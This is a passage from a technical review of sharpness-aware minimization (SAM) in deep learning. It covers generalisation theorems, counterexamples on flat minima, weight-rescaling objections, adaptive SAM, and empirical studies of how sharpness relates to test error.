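Of these results, only the signal-and-noise theorem proves a lower test error for a nonlinear network, so whether its assumptions are realistic matters most. Up to constants and logarithms, it requires each patch to have at least n² entries, where n is the number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a patch would need about 2.5 billion entries, but a whole image has only 3,072. Real images of boats also don't share a fixed vector μ, and their backgrounds are not independent random noise.

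The theorem also assumes that wrong labels are rare. Under that assumption, SAM followed by SGD ends with almost zero training loss, even on the wrong labels, and still has close to the best possible test error. In contrast, the test error of the ResNet-18 with 60% wrong labels rose as the network fitted them. The theorem doesn't cover such high noise, so the two results don't conflict, but it can't explain SAM's gains there.

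Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried to connect the theorem to real images by adding random pixel noise to CIFAR-10 images. If SAM helps mainly by not memorising this noise, its gain should grow with the amount of noise added.

| Variance of added noise | SGD | SAM | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.69% | 97.19% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 95.87% | 96.57% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 92.40% | 93.37% | 13% |
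| 1 | 79.50% | 80.37% | 4% |

SAM's gain grows from 0.50 to 0.97 points and then falls to 0.87. The share of errors it removes hardly changes at first and then falls. These results don't support the mechanism, but they are only weak evidence against it, because heavy noise may destroy information that no optimiser could recover.

A more serious problem is that the timing in the theorem does not match experiments. In the theorem, SAM's benefit comes from early training and survives a switch to SGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried that switch on clean CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34. Networks that changed from SAM to ordinary training within the first 70% of the epochs did no better than networks that never used SAM. Turning SAM on for only about the last tenth of the run, with a larger radius than usual, clearly reduced the test error.

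Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported that SAM helps more when it starts earlier in training. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the baseline accuracy was 76.4%. With ρ = 0.02, accuracy was 77.1% when SAM started after 10% of the run and 76.6% when it started after 90%. But an earlier start also means more SAM steps, so this comparison cannot show that the early steps matter most. A direct test is to stop SAM early, which removed the gain on CIFAR-100.

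When some training labels are wrong, SAM's advantage appears before the network has memorised those labels, which favours a mechanism that acts early in training. Baek and colleagues' account fits this case much better than clean benchmarks, where switching to SAM late in training is enough.

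## Proofs comparing SAM with gradient descent on unseen data

Chen, Zhang and colleagues proved that SAM beats SGD on one artificial kind of data. Other researchers have compared SAM with gradient descent on whole classes of problems, with results much less favourable to SAM. The most general and most negative of these results concerns convex losses. These are easy to minimise, so the comparison depends on which of the many perfect fits each method reaches.

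### A flat solution that fails on new data

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, studied losses that are convex, never negative and β-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes at a rate of at most β. If some weights fit every example exactly, gradient descent and SGD both achieve the optimal rate for population loss, which is of order β/n for n training examples.

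The definition of flatness here is very strict. A minimum is flat with radius R if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within distance R of it. A counterexample under this definition is therefore also a counterexample under milder ones, such as a small top eigenvalue of the Hessian.

Their construction needs 2ⁿ features for n training examples, so a small version has three examples and eight features. Each feature is on or off at random in each example. The model has one weight per feature and a ninth weight that counts in every example. For a given example, let s be the length of the vector made of the ninth weight and the weights of the features that are on. The loss is

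½ max(s − R, 0)².

Each of the eight features has a 1/8 probability of being off in all three training examples, and the probability that this happens to at least one of them is 66%. Suppose it happens to feature 5. The training data then contain no information about the fifth weight, so a method could set it to 1 without raising the training loss. The table compares this choice with two others for R = 0.5.

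| Weights | Training loss | Highest training loss within distance 0.5 | Average loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth weight 1, others 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Ninth weight 0.5, others 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| All weights 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solution in the first row is perfectly flat, but it fails on the half of new examples in which feature 5 is on. Its average loss is half the largest loss that any weights of length up to 1 can have. The solution in the second row is as sharp as a 1-smooth loss allows, but it is perfect on new data.

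In the theorem, the number of features doubles with every extra example, so the probability of a misleading feature stays above one half and the population loss doesn't shrink as n grows. With a fixed number of features, more data would soon remove the problem.

The third row is also flat and perfect on new data, so not every flat solution is bad here. But minimising the worst-case training loss gives no reason to choose the third row over the first. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether a problem exists in which every flat solution does badly on new data.

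### SAM can stop at the edge of a flat region

SAM only approximates the worst-case objective, and even for convex losses the approximation can leave it at a sharp minimum. Schliserman and colleagues prove this with a single weight w and the loss ½ max(w, 0)². The loss is zero for every negative w, so w = −0.5 is a flat minimum with a radius of 0.5. If training starts at w = 0, the gradient is zero, so SAM has no ascent direction and never moves. It stays at the edge of the flat region, where increasing w by ρ raises the loss by ½ρ².

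Other starting points give almost the same result as starting exactly at the edge. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, SAM starting from w = 0.3 crosses zero after 19 steps and stops at −0.0027. The worst step of length 0.05 from there still raises the loss by 0.0011, compared with 0.00125 at the edge. In general, SAM can move at most ηρ into this flat region before its gradient vanishes. Gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss keeps moving towards −0.05, where the loss is zero within the whole radius.

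### How SAM can drift towards a bad solution

Bad solutions exist, and Schliserman and colleagues first show that gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss can reach them. They prove that it reaches a flat minimum and that its population loss can still be of order η²(ρ − R)²T after T steps, provided that ρ is sufficiently larger than R. Their proof gives the method a new harmful direction at every step. Several perturbations raise the training loss equally, and the proof assumes that the method always uses the harmful one.

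For SAM itself, they prove a lower bound of order

η²ρ²T

on the population loss. It holds with probability at least 1/3 over the training set, if ηρ ≤ 1/(2√T) and the flat region has radius zero.

The proof relies on the normalised ascent step. As before, one feature is off in every training example, but it now has T weights instead of one. The loss links these weights in a chain, so that moving one weight creates a tiny gradient in the next. Suppose this gradient has length 0.000001. Gradient descent with η = 0.04 would move the next weight by 0.00000004. SAM divides the gradient by its length, so its ascent step has length 0.05 and reaches a point where the gradient is also about 0.05. The descent step then moves the weight by 0.002, 50,000 times as far.

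This happens at almost every step, each time with a new weight. After T steps, the weights that the training data don't constrain have a total squared length of order η²ρ²T. The training loss stays close to zero, but half of all new examples have the feature switched on, and their loss is proportional to that squared length. With η = 0.04, ρ = 0.05 and T = 50,000, η²ρ²T is 0.2, which the theorem multiplies by an unspecified constant.

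### An upper bound from stability

The same paper uses algorithmic stability to prove an upper bound for SAM, as Sun and Lin do. If a trained model depends little on any single example, its loss on new data must be close to its loss on the training data. Schliserman and colleagues compare a run of SAM on the full training set with a run on the same set without one example, and bound how far the two runs drift apart.

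Leaving out one example changes each gradient descent step by an amount proportional to 1/n. SAM adds another difference, because even a tiny change in the gradient can turn the ascent step in a completely different direction. Two ascent steps of length ρ can end up 2ρ apart, so the proof allows the squared distance between the runs to grow by up to 4ηβρ² at every step, however large n is.

With T = n steps and a learning rate proportional to 1/β, the expected population loss is at most of order

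β/n + βρ²n.

The β/n is the rate for gradient descent, and the other term is the price of the ascent step. For ρ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, ρ²n is 125, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The extra term is no larger than β/n only if ρ ≤ 1/n, which here is 0.00002. (The paper states this form for a ρ that exceeds the flat radius by at most order 1/√T, but the term that this condition controls is smaller than βρ²n anyway.)

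Together, the upper and lower bounds show that the extra term cannot shrink much for this class of problems. The upper bound alone would not show that SAM does badly, because the proof might be loose. The two terms, ηβ²ρ²T and η²ρ²T, have the same order when η is close to 1/β.

### How much the counterexamples matter

Schliserman and colleagues say their separation between SAM and gradient descent is a worst case. It needs a specially built loss and data distribution, and particular settings such as a large learning rate. The lower bounds apply when ρ is larger than the flat region, and they don't know what happens when it is smaller.

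The number of weights in the construction also grows exponentially with the size of the training set. The lower bound for SAM needs more than 2ⁿT weights for n training examples and T steps. A model with 36.5 million weights, like the wide residual network in the CIFAR experiments, is large enough for 20 examples and 20 steps, but not for 21 of each. For 50,000 examples, the number of weights would have more than 15,000 digits.

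I think these results refute the general claim that flat minima do well on new data, but I don't see them as a reason to expect SAM to fail on images. They mean that any proof of SAM's advantage has to use something specific about the network or the data.

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, 2025) proves that flat solutions of two-layer ReLU networks generalise, but at a rate that worsens exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. Solutions with small weights, which weight decay favours, do not have this problem.

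The paper calls the cause neural shattering. In high dimensions, a hidden unit's weights can easily point in a direction that separates a few data points from the rest. Such a unit can have large weights and still barely affect the curvature, because it's inactive for almost every example. Vardhan and colleagues showed that the flattest solutions did well with only as many examples as dimensions, but for labels that depend on a few directions. Liang considers a much wider range of functions.

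### Strongly convex losses

SAM does get a better stability bound than SGD if the loss curves upwards by at least some amount μ > 0 in every direction. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilizing Sharpness-aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy*, analysed SAM with one example per step and without normalising the ascent step. They assumed a β-smooth loss whose gradients have length at most G. After a long run, the expected generalisation gap is at most

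2G²(μ + β) / (nμβ(1 + μρ)).

Setting ρ = 0 gives the bound for SGD, so SAM's bound is lower by a factor of 1 + μρ. Without normalisation, the ascent step makes the valley look steeper. Two runs in the same valley therefore move towards each other faster, which removes more of the difference caused by the missing example.

The improvement is tiny unless the loss is almost equally curved in every direction, because the theorem requires ρ < 4μ²/(β(β − μ)²). In a valley with curvatures 10 and 1, like the one in the worked SAM step, ρ must be below 0.0049, so the bound improves by less than 0.5%. If the larger curvature is 100, the improvement is at most 0.0004%. The theorem also requires a smaller learning rate than SGD does, and the upper limit on it falls to zero as ρ approaches its maximum.

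A smaller generalisation gap lowers the population loss only if the training loss doesn't rise by more than the gap shrinks. Tan and colleagues also bound the training loss, and their bound is worse for SAM. As the learning rate goes to zero, the bound for SGD also goes to zero, but the bound for SAM still contains the constant ρβ²G²/(4μ(μ + β)). They conclude that SAM does not necessarily perform better on unseen data.

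In the same valley, with ρ = 0.0025, η = 0.05, G = 1 and 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap is about 0.00004 for both methods. The bound on the excess training loss is 0.125 for SGD and 4.6 for SAM. Much of that difference comes from a loose proof, since the bound for SAM goes to infinity as ρ shrinks to zero, even though SAM then becomes SGD. The bounds therefore don't show which method does better.

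### Wide networks with one hidden layer

Sun and Lin use a stability argument to prove a bound that does not depend on the number of weights. The argument works even though the problem is not convex, because the loss of a very wide network with smooth activations and fixed output weights is almost convex.

The proof also shows how large the penalty for the ascent step is. Removing one example changes each step of gradient descent by at most a multiple of that example's loss divided by n. Over the whole run the training losses add up to at most 4D²/η, where D is the distance from the starting weights to weights that fit the data well. The ascent step adds a term that grows with ρ at every step, so for full-batch SAM the gap is at most

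8eC · D²/n + 4eβηρT.

Here e is about 2.718 and C depends on the inputs and the loss. With β = 1, η = 0.1, T = 50,000 and the usual ρ = 0.05, the second term is about 2,700, so the theorem restricts ρ to a few billionths.

The theorem also requires a network far wider than those used in practice. With tanh activation, logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1, the network must have at least 1,024·D⁴ hidden units. For data that a linear rule separates with the largest possible margin, the paper's formula gives a D of about 21.6 at a target training loss of 1/50,000, so the minimum width is about 220 million units.

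Sun and Lin also prove a version for SAM with one random example per step. It allows a larger radius, up to D/T, but requires a learning rate of at most 1/(4βT), which is so small that the network hardly trains. In the tanh example the gradients have length at most 1 and β is at least 1, so T steps can move the weights by at most 0.25 in total and change the output for any input by at most 0.25. If the network starts with an output of zero, its logistic loss can fall from 0.69 to no lower than 0.58. The gap between training and population loss is small here mainly because the network has learned so little.

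### Stability and memorisation in trained networks

In these proofs, a network does well on new data because it depends only weakly on each training example. Measurements on real networks give little sign that SAM weakens this dependence. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, tested how easily an attacker can tell whether an example was in the training set. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 80.30% with SGD and 81.60% with SAM, but a simple attack based on the network's confidence was right 77.19% of the time with SGD and 79.10% with SAM.

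A stronger attack trains many other networks for comparison. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified 27.0% of the CIFAR-100 training images for a network trained with SGD and 31.0% for one trained with SAM. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 8.8% and 12.5%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' confidence on unseen images. Networks trained with SGD more often make extremely confident predictions on unseen images, and the attacker mistakes those images for training images. With SAM, confidence on unseen images varies less, so the attacker can separate them from training images more easily. A network can therefore make fewer errors on new data and still reveal more about its training set.

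They also estimated how much each CIFAR-100 image depends on being in the training set. An image's memorisation score is the probability that the network classifies it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Scores were higher under SAM than under SGD for a large share of images, mostly those with scores in the low and middle range. Many of these were clear but unusual pictures, such as tigers in water. On this account, SAM does better because it learns from rare examples that SGD neglects.

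This comparison is weaker than the attack results. The average score over the training set is the accuracy on training images minus the accuracy on left-out ones, which is the generalisation gap. If both networks fit their training images equally well, the one with the higher average score should also have the higher test error, but SAM had the higher average score and the lower test error. This conflict most likely arises because Kim and colleagues took the SGD scores from an earlier public release, so the two sets of networks may differ in more than the optimiser.

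### Regression with noisy labels

In a simple enough model, the prediction error of both methods can be calculated exactly instead of bounded. Behdin and Mazumder (2023), in *On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, did this for least squares and for a ReLU network in which no hidden unit switches on or off for any training example. The mechanism that Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied depends on such switches, so it can't occur here. Behdin and Mazumder used full-batch SAM without normalisation, and labels equal to a true value plus noise of variance σ².

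In a direction of curvature d, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηd. SAM multiplies it by 1 − ηd(1 + ρd), so it learns faster, especially in steep directions. After k steps, with x for this factor raised to the power k, each direction contributes an amount proportional to

(starting error)² · x² + σ²(1 − x)².

The first part is the bias, the signal the model has not yet learned. The second is the variance, the noise it has learned. SAM always has lower bias and higher variance than gradient descent, so it does better when there is little noise or training stops early, and it can do worse otherwise. The table shows a single direction with curvature 1, a starting error of 1, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5.

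| Noise variance | Gradient descent, 10 steps | SAM, 10 steps | Gradient descent, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.546 | 0.684 | 0.786 |

Twenty steps of gradient descent take as much computation as ten steps of SAM, and they do better in the first two rows. In a single direction, SAM is gradient descent with a larger learning rate, here 0.15 instead of 0.1. This makes up for the extra gradient SAM computes at each step only if ρd is above about 1. With several directions, SAM also changes the order in which the model learns them, so gradient descent with a larger learning rate no longer matches it exactly.

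The model suggests using a large ρ early in training, when bias dominates, and reducing it later. Behdin and Mazumder tried this with a ResNet-50. Final accuracy was 96.42% on CIFAR-10 and 82.02% on CIFAR-100, barely above the 96.31% and 82.01% reached with fixed ρ. After 50 epochs, though, the decaying schedule was ahead by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100.

The paper's largest theoretical advantage for SAM is in kernel regression with an indefinite kernel. In this setting, the updates behave like gradient steps on a quadratic loss that curves downwards in some directions, and without noise the true solution lies at the saddle point. Gradient descent moves away from the saddle point, and its error grows without limit. If ρ is larger than 1/|d| for every negative curvature d, SAM moves towards the saddle point and its error stays bounded.

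SAM's attraction to saddle points is a disadvantage when the saddle point is not the right solution. Tan and colleagues trained a small linear autoencoder and found that SAM took longer than SGD to leave a saddle point, and with a large enough ρ it didn't leave at all. SAM's advantage in kernel regression therefore depends on where the true solution lies. The error in all these calculations is also measured at the training inputs, against noise-free labels, so the results don't cover new inputs.

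### The theorems side by side

The table includes three results from earlier sections: the PAC-Bayes bound, the sparse-regression result and the separation on signal-and-noise data. In the rows on strongly convex losses and regression, μ is the smallest curvature and d is the curvature in a given direction.

| Result | Model | Main assumptions | Permitted ρ | SAM against gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
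| Foret and colleagues | Any network | Loss between 0 and 1; noise does not lower the population loss | Any | No comparison |
| Schliserman and colleagues, lower bound | Smooth convex loss | Worst-case data; more than 2ⁿT weights | ηρ ≤ 1/(2√T) | SAM can be worse, with a loss of order η²ρ²T |
| Schliserman and colleagues, upper bound | Smooth convex loss | Full batch; η ≤ 1/(4β); a perfect fit exists | Any | SAM's bound has an extra βρ²n when T = n |
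| Tan and colleagues | Strongly convex, smooth loss | No normalisation; small η | Below 4μ²/(β(β − μ)²) | Slightly smaller bound on the gap; total error may be higher |
| Sun and Lin | One very wide hidden layer | Full batch; smooth activation | At most 1/(ηT²) | Same rate; ρ only adds a penalty |
| Behdin and Mazumder, regression | Least squares, or ReLU units that never switch | Full batch; no normalisation; error at training inputs | ηd(1 + ρd) < 1 | SAM better with little noise or few steps |
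| Behdin and Mazumder, kernels | Kernel regression with an indefinite kernel | As above, with some negative curvatures | Above 1/\|d\| for each negative d | SAM's error stays bounded; gradient descent's does not |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Diagonal linear network | No normalisation; infinitesimal steps; zero training loss | Small | SAM favours sparser solutions; no bound on test error |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | One convolutional layer | Signal and independent noise patches; at least order n² entries per patch | A suitable fixed value | SAM better for medium signal strengths |

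## Whether flatter solutions have lower test error

If the flatness explanation is right, flatter networks should have lower test error than sharper ones that fit the training data equally well. People mean three things by this. The weakest claim is that sharpness and test error are correlated among networks trained in nearly the same way. A stronger claim is that sharpness predicts which of two differently trained networks has lower test error. The strongest, which the usual account of SAM depends on, is that lowering sharpness causes test error to fall.

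### Curvature with and without SAM

SAM makes networks flatter by the usual measures. Foret and colleagues found that it reduced the top Hessian eigenvalue of a wide residual network from about 24 to 1.0, and the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the fifth largest from as much as 11.4 to 2.6, so it flattened the steepest directions most. They left out batch normalisation because it makes the Hessian harder to interpret. The changes were smaller in other networks. The top eigenvalue fell by 43% in Deng and Pang's ResNet-18, and the trace fell by 44% in Chang and Khanna's experiment.

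Foret and colleagues also tested whether m-sharpness predicts the generalisation gap, using two public collections of trained networks. M-sharpness predicted the gap better when m was smaller, and better than sharpness computed on the whole training set, which is the quantity in their theorem.

SAM's networks are flatter and more accurate than those from ordinary training. But SAM could produce these two effects separately, and networks that compute the same function can have different measured curvature.

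### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that the same network can look flat or sharp depending on how its weights are scaled. Take a network with one input and two weights,

f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0).

Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 does not change the model's outputs. With one training example, x = 1 with target 1, and the loss ½(f(x) − 1)², every pair of positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss. The Hessian at each such pair has a single nonzero eigenvalue, w₁² + w₂². The last column of the table uses the adaptive measure explained below.

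| w₁ and w₂ | Output for x = 2 | Top eigenvalue | Sharpness, ρ = 0.05 | Adaptive sharpness, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 3 and 1/3 | 2 | 9.1 | 0.011 | 0.0026 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 2 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.0026 |

The three networks give the same output on every input, so they have the same test error, but the last is about 50 times sharper than the first.

Dinh and colleagues proved that one can rescale the layers of any ReLU network with one hidden layer, without changing its outputs, to make the top Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is nonzero. The trace grows too, because at a minimum it is at least as large as the top eigenvalue. Rescaling can also increase the worst-case loss over a ball around the minimum. If one shrinks the first layer until its norm equals the ball's radius and enlarges the second to compensate,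 the ball contains a point where the first layer is zero. There the network gives the same output for every input, so the loss is high. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region also fails. The rescaled copies of a network form an unbounded set, so the region around every minimum has infinite volume and all minima count as equally flat.

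The problem also arises without deliberate rescaling. According to *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), differences of scale are common in comparisons of networks trained with different optimisers. SAM itself may change the scale. In the two-weight network, moving towards lower curvature means moving towards w₁ = w₂ = 1, which changes no prediction. Some of the measured drop in curvature under SAM could come from such rescaling.

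The objection refutes the claim that sharp solutions must have high test error. It is weaker against the claim that the flattest solutions have low test error, because rescaling can make a network arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the example, w₁² + w₂² can't fall below 2.

### Adaptive sharpness and adaptive SAM

One reply is to measure each perturbation relative to the size of the weight it changes. *ASAM* defines adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in the loss over all ε with

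√( Σᵢ (εᵢ/wᵢ)² ) ≤ ρ.

A weight of 10 may then move 100 times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight network, the perturbation multiplies w₁ by 1 + a and w₂ by 1 + b, with a² + b² ≤ ρ². This multiplies the product w₁w₂ by (1 + a)(1 + b) whatever the scale of the weights, so all three networks have the same adaptive sharpness. Kwon and colleagues proved that adaptive sharpness stays the same under every rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged.

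Adaptive SAM (ASAM) uses the same idea in the ascent step. With gᵢ for the gradient of the i-th weight, the perturbation is

εᵢ = ρ wᵢ² gᵢ / √( Σⱼ wⱼ² gⱼ² ).

ASAM uses the same descent step as SAM. Near the weights (10, 0.1) with ρ = 0.05, SAM's ascent step changes the first weight by 0.005% and the second by 50%, while ASAM's ascent step changes each by 3.5%.

Kwon and colleagues varied the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and measured the rank correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap. It was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. The difference was largest for weight decay, where the correlation was −0.297 for ordinary sharpness and 0.534 for adaptive sharpness. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the weights, so a perturbation of fixed length disturbs the network more, even when the network does better on new data.

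ASAM also had higher mean accuracy than SAM on all eight CIFAR-10 networks and all eight CIFAR-100 networks, usually by less than a percentage point. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 76.63% with ASAM and 76.39% with SAM after 100 epochs, and 75.79% with SGD after 200. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, however, ASAM reached 67.69%, compared with 68.35% for SGD and 69.92% for SAM. Kwon and colleagues tuned ASAM's ρ on CIFAR but took SAM's from Foret and colleagues, which may account for part of ASAM's lead.

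### Sharpness and test error in larger studies

Most evidence that flatter solutions have lower test error came from convolutional networks trained on small images. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with transformers, larger data sets and fine-tuned models. It used adaptive sharpness, which stays the same when weights are rescaled without changing the network's outputs, so the rescaling objection does not apply.

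They also computed sharpness both with and without normalising the network's outputs, because the scale of the outputs can affect it. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its last layer by a constant greater than one lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness without changing any predicted class.

They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and a weak one, that the flattest networks do well even if some sharp ones do too. In the table, a positive correlation means that sharper networks tend to have higher test error.

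| Networks | What differed between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, epochs, augmentation and others | No useful link on ImageNet, negative on three sets of unusual images |
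| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on a sentence-pair task | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation, mixup | Strong within groups, 0.30 and −0.36 overall for two versions of the measure |
| 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | The same | Never strongly positive, down to −0.68 |

None of these collections supported even the weak hypothesis. The ResNets came closest, as their sharpness correlated well with test error among networks trained with the same augmentation and mixup, but the correlation did not hold across groups with different augmentation. Some vision transformers had the same test error even though their sharpness differed by a factor of ten.

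Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. A larger learning rate led to flatter solutions in both CIFAR-10 collections and in the CLIP models. In ResNets trained from scratch, a large learning rate also tends to lower the test error, so flatter networks do better. In fine-tuning, a large learning rate destroys useful features that CLIP learned from its much larger original data set, and the flatter networks do worse on sketches and other unusual images. The learning rate could therefore produce a positive correlation in one setting and a negative one in another, even if flatness itself had no effect.

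They also showed in a two-layer diagonal linear network that no single sharpness measure can suit all data. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, and features that are uncorrelated and equal in size, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients |βⱼ| and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βⱼ|. Compare two coefficient vectors from the earlier three-feature example:

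| Coefficients | Average-case adaptive sharpness | Worst-case adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The first vector is flatter on average and the second is flatter in the worst case. Which has lower test error depends on whether the true vector is sparse or dense. If the data met the condition on the features exactly, only one vector would fit them perfectly, so the formulas are a guide to the general case. In 200 such networks trained on a sparse problem, average-case adaptive sharpness had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while the correlation for worst-case sharpness could even be negative.

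### Flatter networks with higher test error

The weak hypothesis also fails in ordinary training runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured m-sharpness, with m = 128, for networks that all had zero training error, the same weight decay and no artificial rescaling. They trained the networks with batches of 128 or 1,024. SAM with batches of 1,024 found flatter minima than ordinary training with batches of 128, but its test error was higher.

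| Data | Ordinary training, batch 128 | SAM, batch 1,024 (flatter) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.17% | 6.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.06% | 28.31% |

At every perturbation radius, m-sharpness failed to rank the four combinations of method and batch size correctly by test error, although it gave the right order for SAM and ordinary training when both used the same batch size.

They also argued that m-sharpness can't distinguish between the solutions of a linear model. A perturbation of length ρ changes the output for an input x by at most ρ‖x‖, whatever the weights are, and they concluded that all minimisers have the same 1-sharpness. The argument is incomplete for the losses they consider, because the rise in loss also depends on the margin the weights give each example. The argument is exact for a squared loss, (prediction − target)². In the three-feature example, both training inputs have squared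 length 3, so every perfect fit of a linear model has a 1-sharpness of 3ρ². The weights (0, 0, 1) and (0.35, 0.35, 0.5) are both perfect fits, but they do very differently on new data. The Hessian of linear regression is the same at every point, so its top eigenvalue and trace can't distinguish between them either.

### Flat networks that memorise

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether all the flattest perfect fits do well on new data in small ReLU networks and, if some don't, whether SAM fails too. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian and used 1-SAM, which reduces this trace according to their earlier theorem.

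The task, from Chang and Khanna's analysis, is to predict the product of the first two inputs. Wen and colleagues used d = 30 inputs, each +1 or −1, and trained on 100 of the roughly one billion possible examples. The networks have one hidden layer and differ only in small details.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest fits do well? | Does 1-SAM do well? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
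| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for certain training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term, a constant that shifts the level at which a hidden unit becomes active, lets a network memorise the training set. Each input is a corner of a cube, so a plane can separate it from all the others. Wen and colleagues assign one hidden unit to each training example and set the unit's bias so that it responds only to that example. The network is then correct on every training example and outputs zero for every other input.

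This network is also as flat as any perfect fit can be. For a squared loss, the trace at a perfect fit is

(2/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. Each term ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² is at least 2√(d + 1), so for d = 30 the trace is at least 22.3. The memorising network reaches this minimum. So does a network with four hidden units that computes the product of the first two inputs and is right on every new input. The trace gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

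Memorising is harder without bias terms. A unit that responds to an input x does not respond to −x and is active on about half of all inputs, so it can't single out one example from a large training set. Wen and colleagues proved that the flattest fits without bias terms have a population loss of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

The experiments with 1-SAM agree with the theory in the first three rows. With bias terms, 1-SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it did much worse on new data, and its test performance got even worse after 4,000 epochs. With batch normalisation, 1-SAM found the simple rule. The first-layer weights on the two useful inputs each had a length of about 42.5, and the weights on every other input had a length of at most 5.65.

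Flatness alone can't explain the last row. With layer normalisation, which divides the hidden activations by their total length, a memorising network is again among the flattest, but 1-SAM found a solution that was almost perfect on new data. Something other than the trace must have led it to that solution, and Wen and colleagues did not identify what.

### Whether smoother data rescue the claim

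The memorising network depends on every training input being a corner of the set, which is unusual. The convex counterexample of Schliserman and colleagues also depends on an unusual property of the data, that a feature is off in every training example. Vardhan and colleagues regard such discrete inputs as artificial and use Gaussian ones in their proof that the flattest fits do well. They argue that Gaussian inputs do not all lie at corners when there are as many examples as dimensions.

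But they do. Three points in three-dimensional space form a triangle, and each is a corner of it. The same holds for d random points in d dimensions. It also causes a problem for their theorem about networks without bias terms. Take two features, the training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1, and the network

f(x) = max(x₁ − Mx₂, 0) + max(x₂ − Mx₁, 0), with M > 0.

Each unit responds to only one training example, so the network fits both examples perfectly for any M. With the paper's scaling of the loss, the trace of the Hessian is 2 for every M, which is the smallest value a perfect fit can have. The output for the new input (1, −1) is 1 + M, so the error on that input can be arbitrarily large.

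The same construction works for Gaussian inputs whenever there are no more examples than dimensions, so the theorem can't hold for ReLU networks with exactly n = d examples, as they claim it does. With more than about twice as many examples as dimensions, a unit without a bias can no longer single out one example, and the theorem may well hold. With bias terms, the memorising solution is possible again, because nearly all random points in high dimensions are corners of their convex hull, even when there are many more points than dimensions. This conflicts with their remark that the theorem carries over to networks with bias terms.

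Rescaling can't turn every solution with high test error into one of the flattest, so the objection of Dinh and colleagues doesn't by itself rule out a link between flatness and test error. But whether the link exists depends on the number of examples and on details as small as a bias term.

### Sharpness together with complexity

Sharpness and complexity together predicted the generalisation gap well in most of the settings Cheng and colleagues examined, but only with suitable measures of each. They tried four measures of sharpness and four of complexity. The table below gives their contradiction rate, which is how often the flatter and less complex network of a pair still has the larger gap. A rate of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing.

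The first two columns of figures measure complexity by the length of the weight vector, and the last two by the function norm, which is the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. "Local" sharpness is the trace of the adaptive Hessian. "Wide" sharpness is the average rise in loss when random noise is added to each weight, with a standard deviation of half that weight's size.

| Networks | Weight length, local | Weight length, wide | Function norm, local | Function norm, wide |
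|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13, no batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| Wide residual network, no batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Several architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
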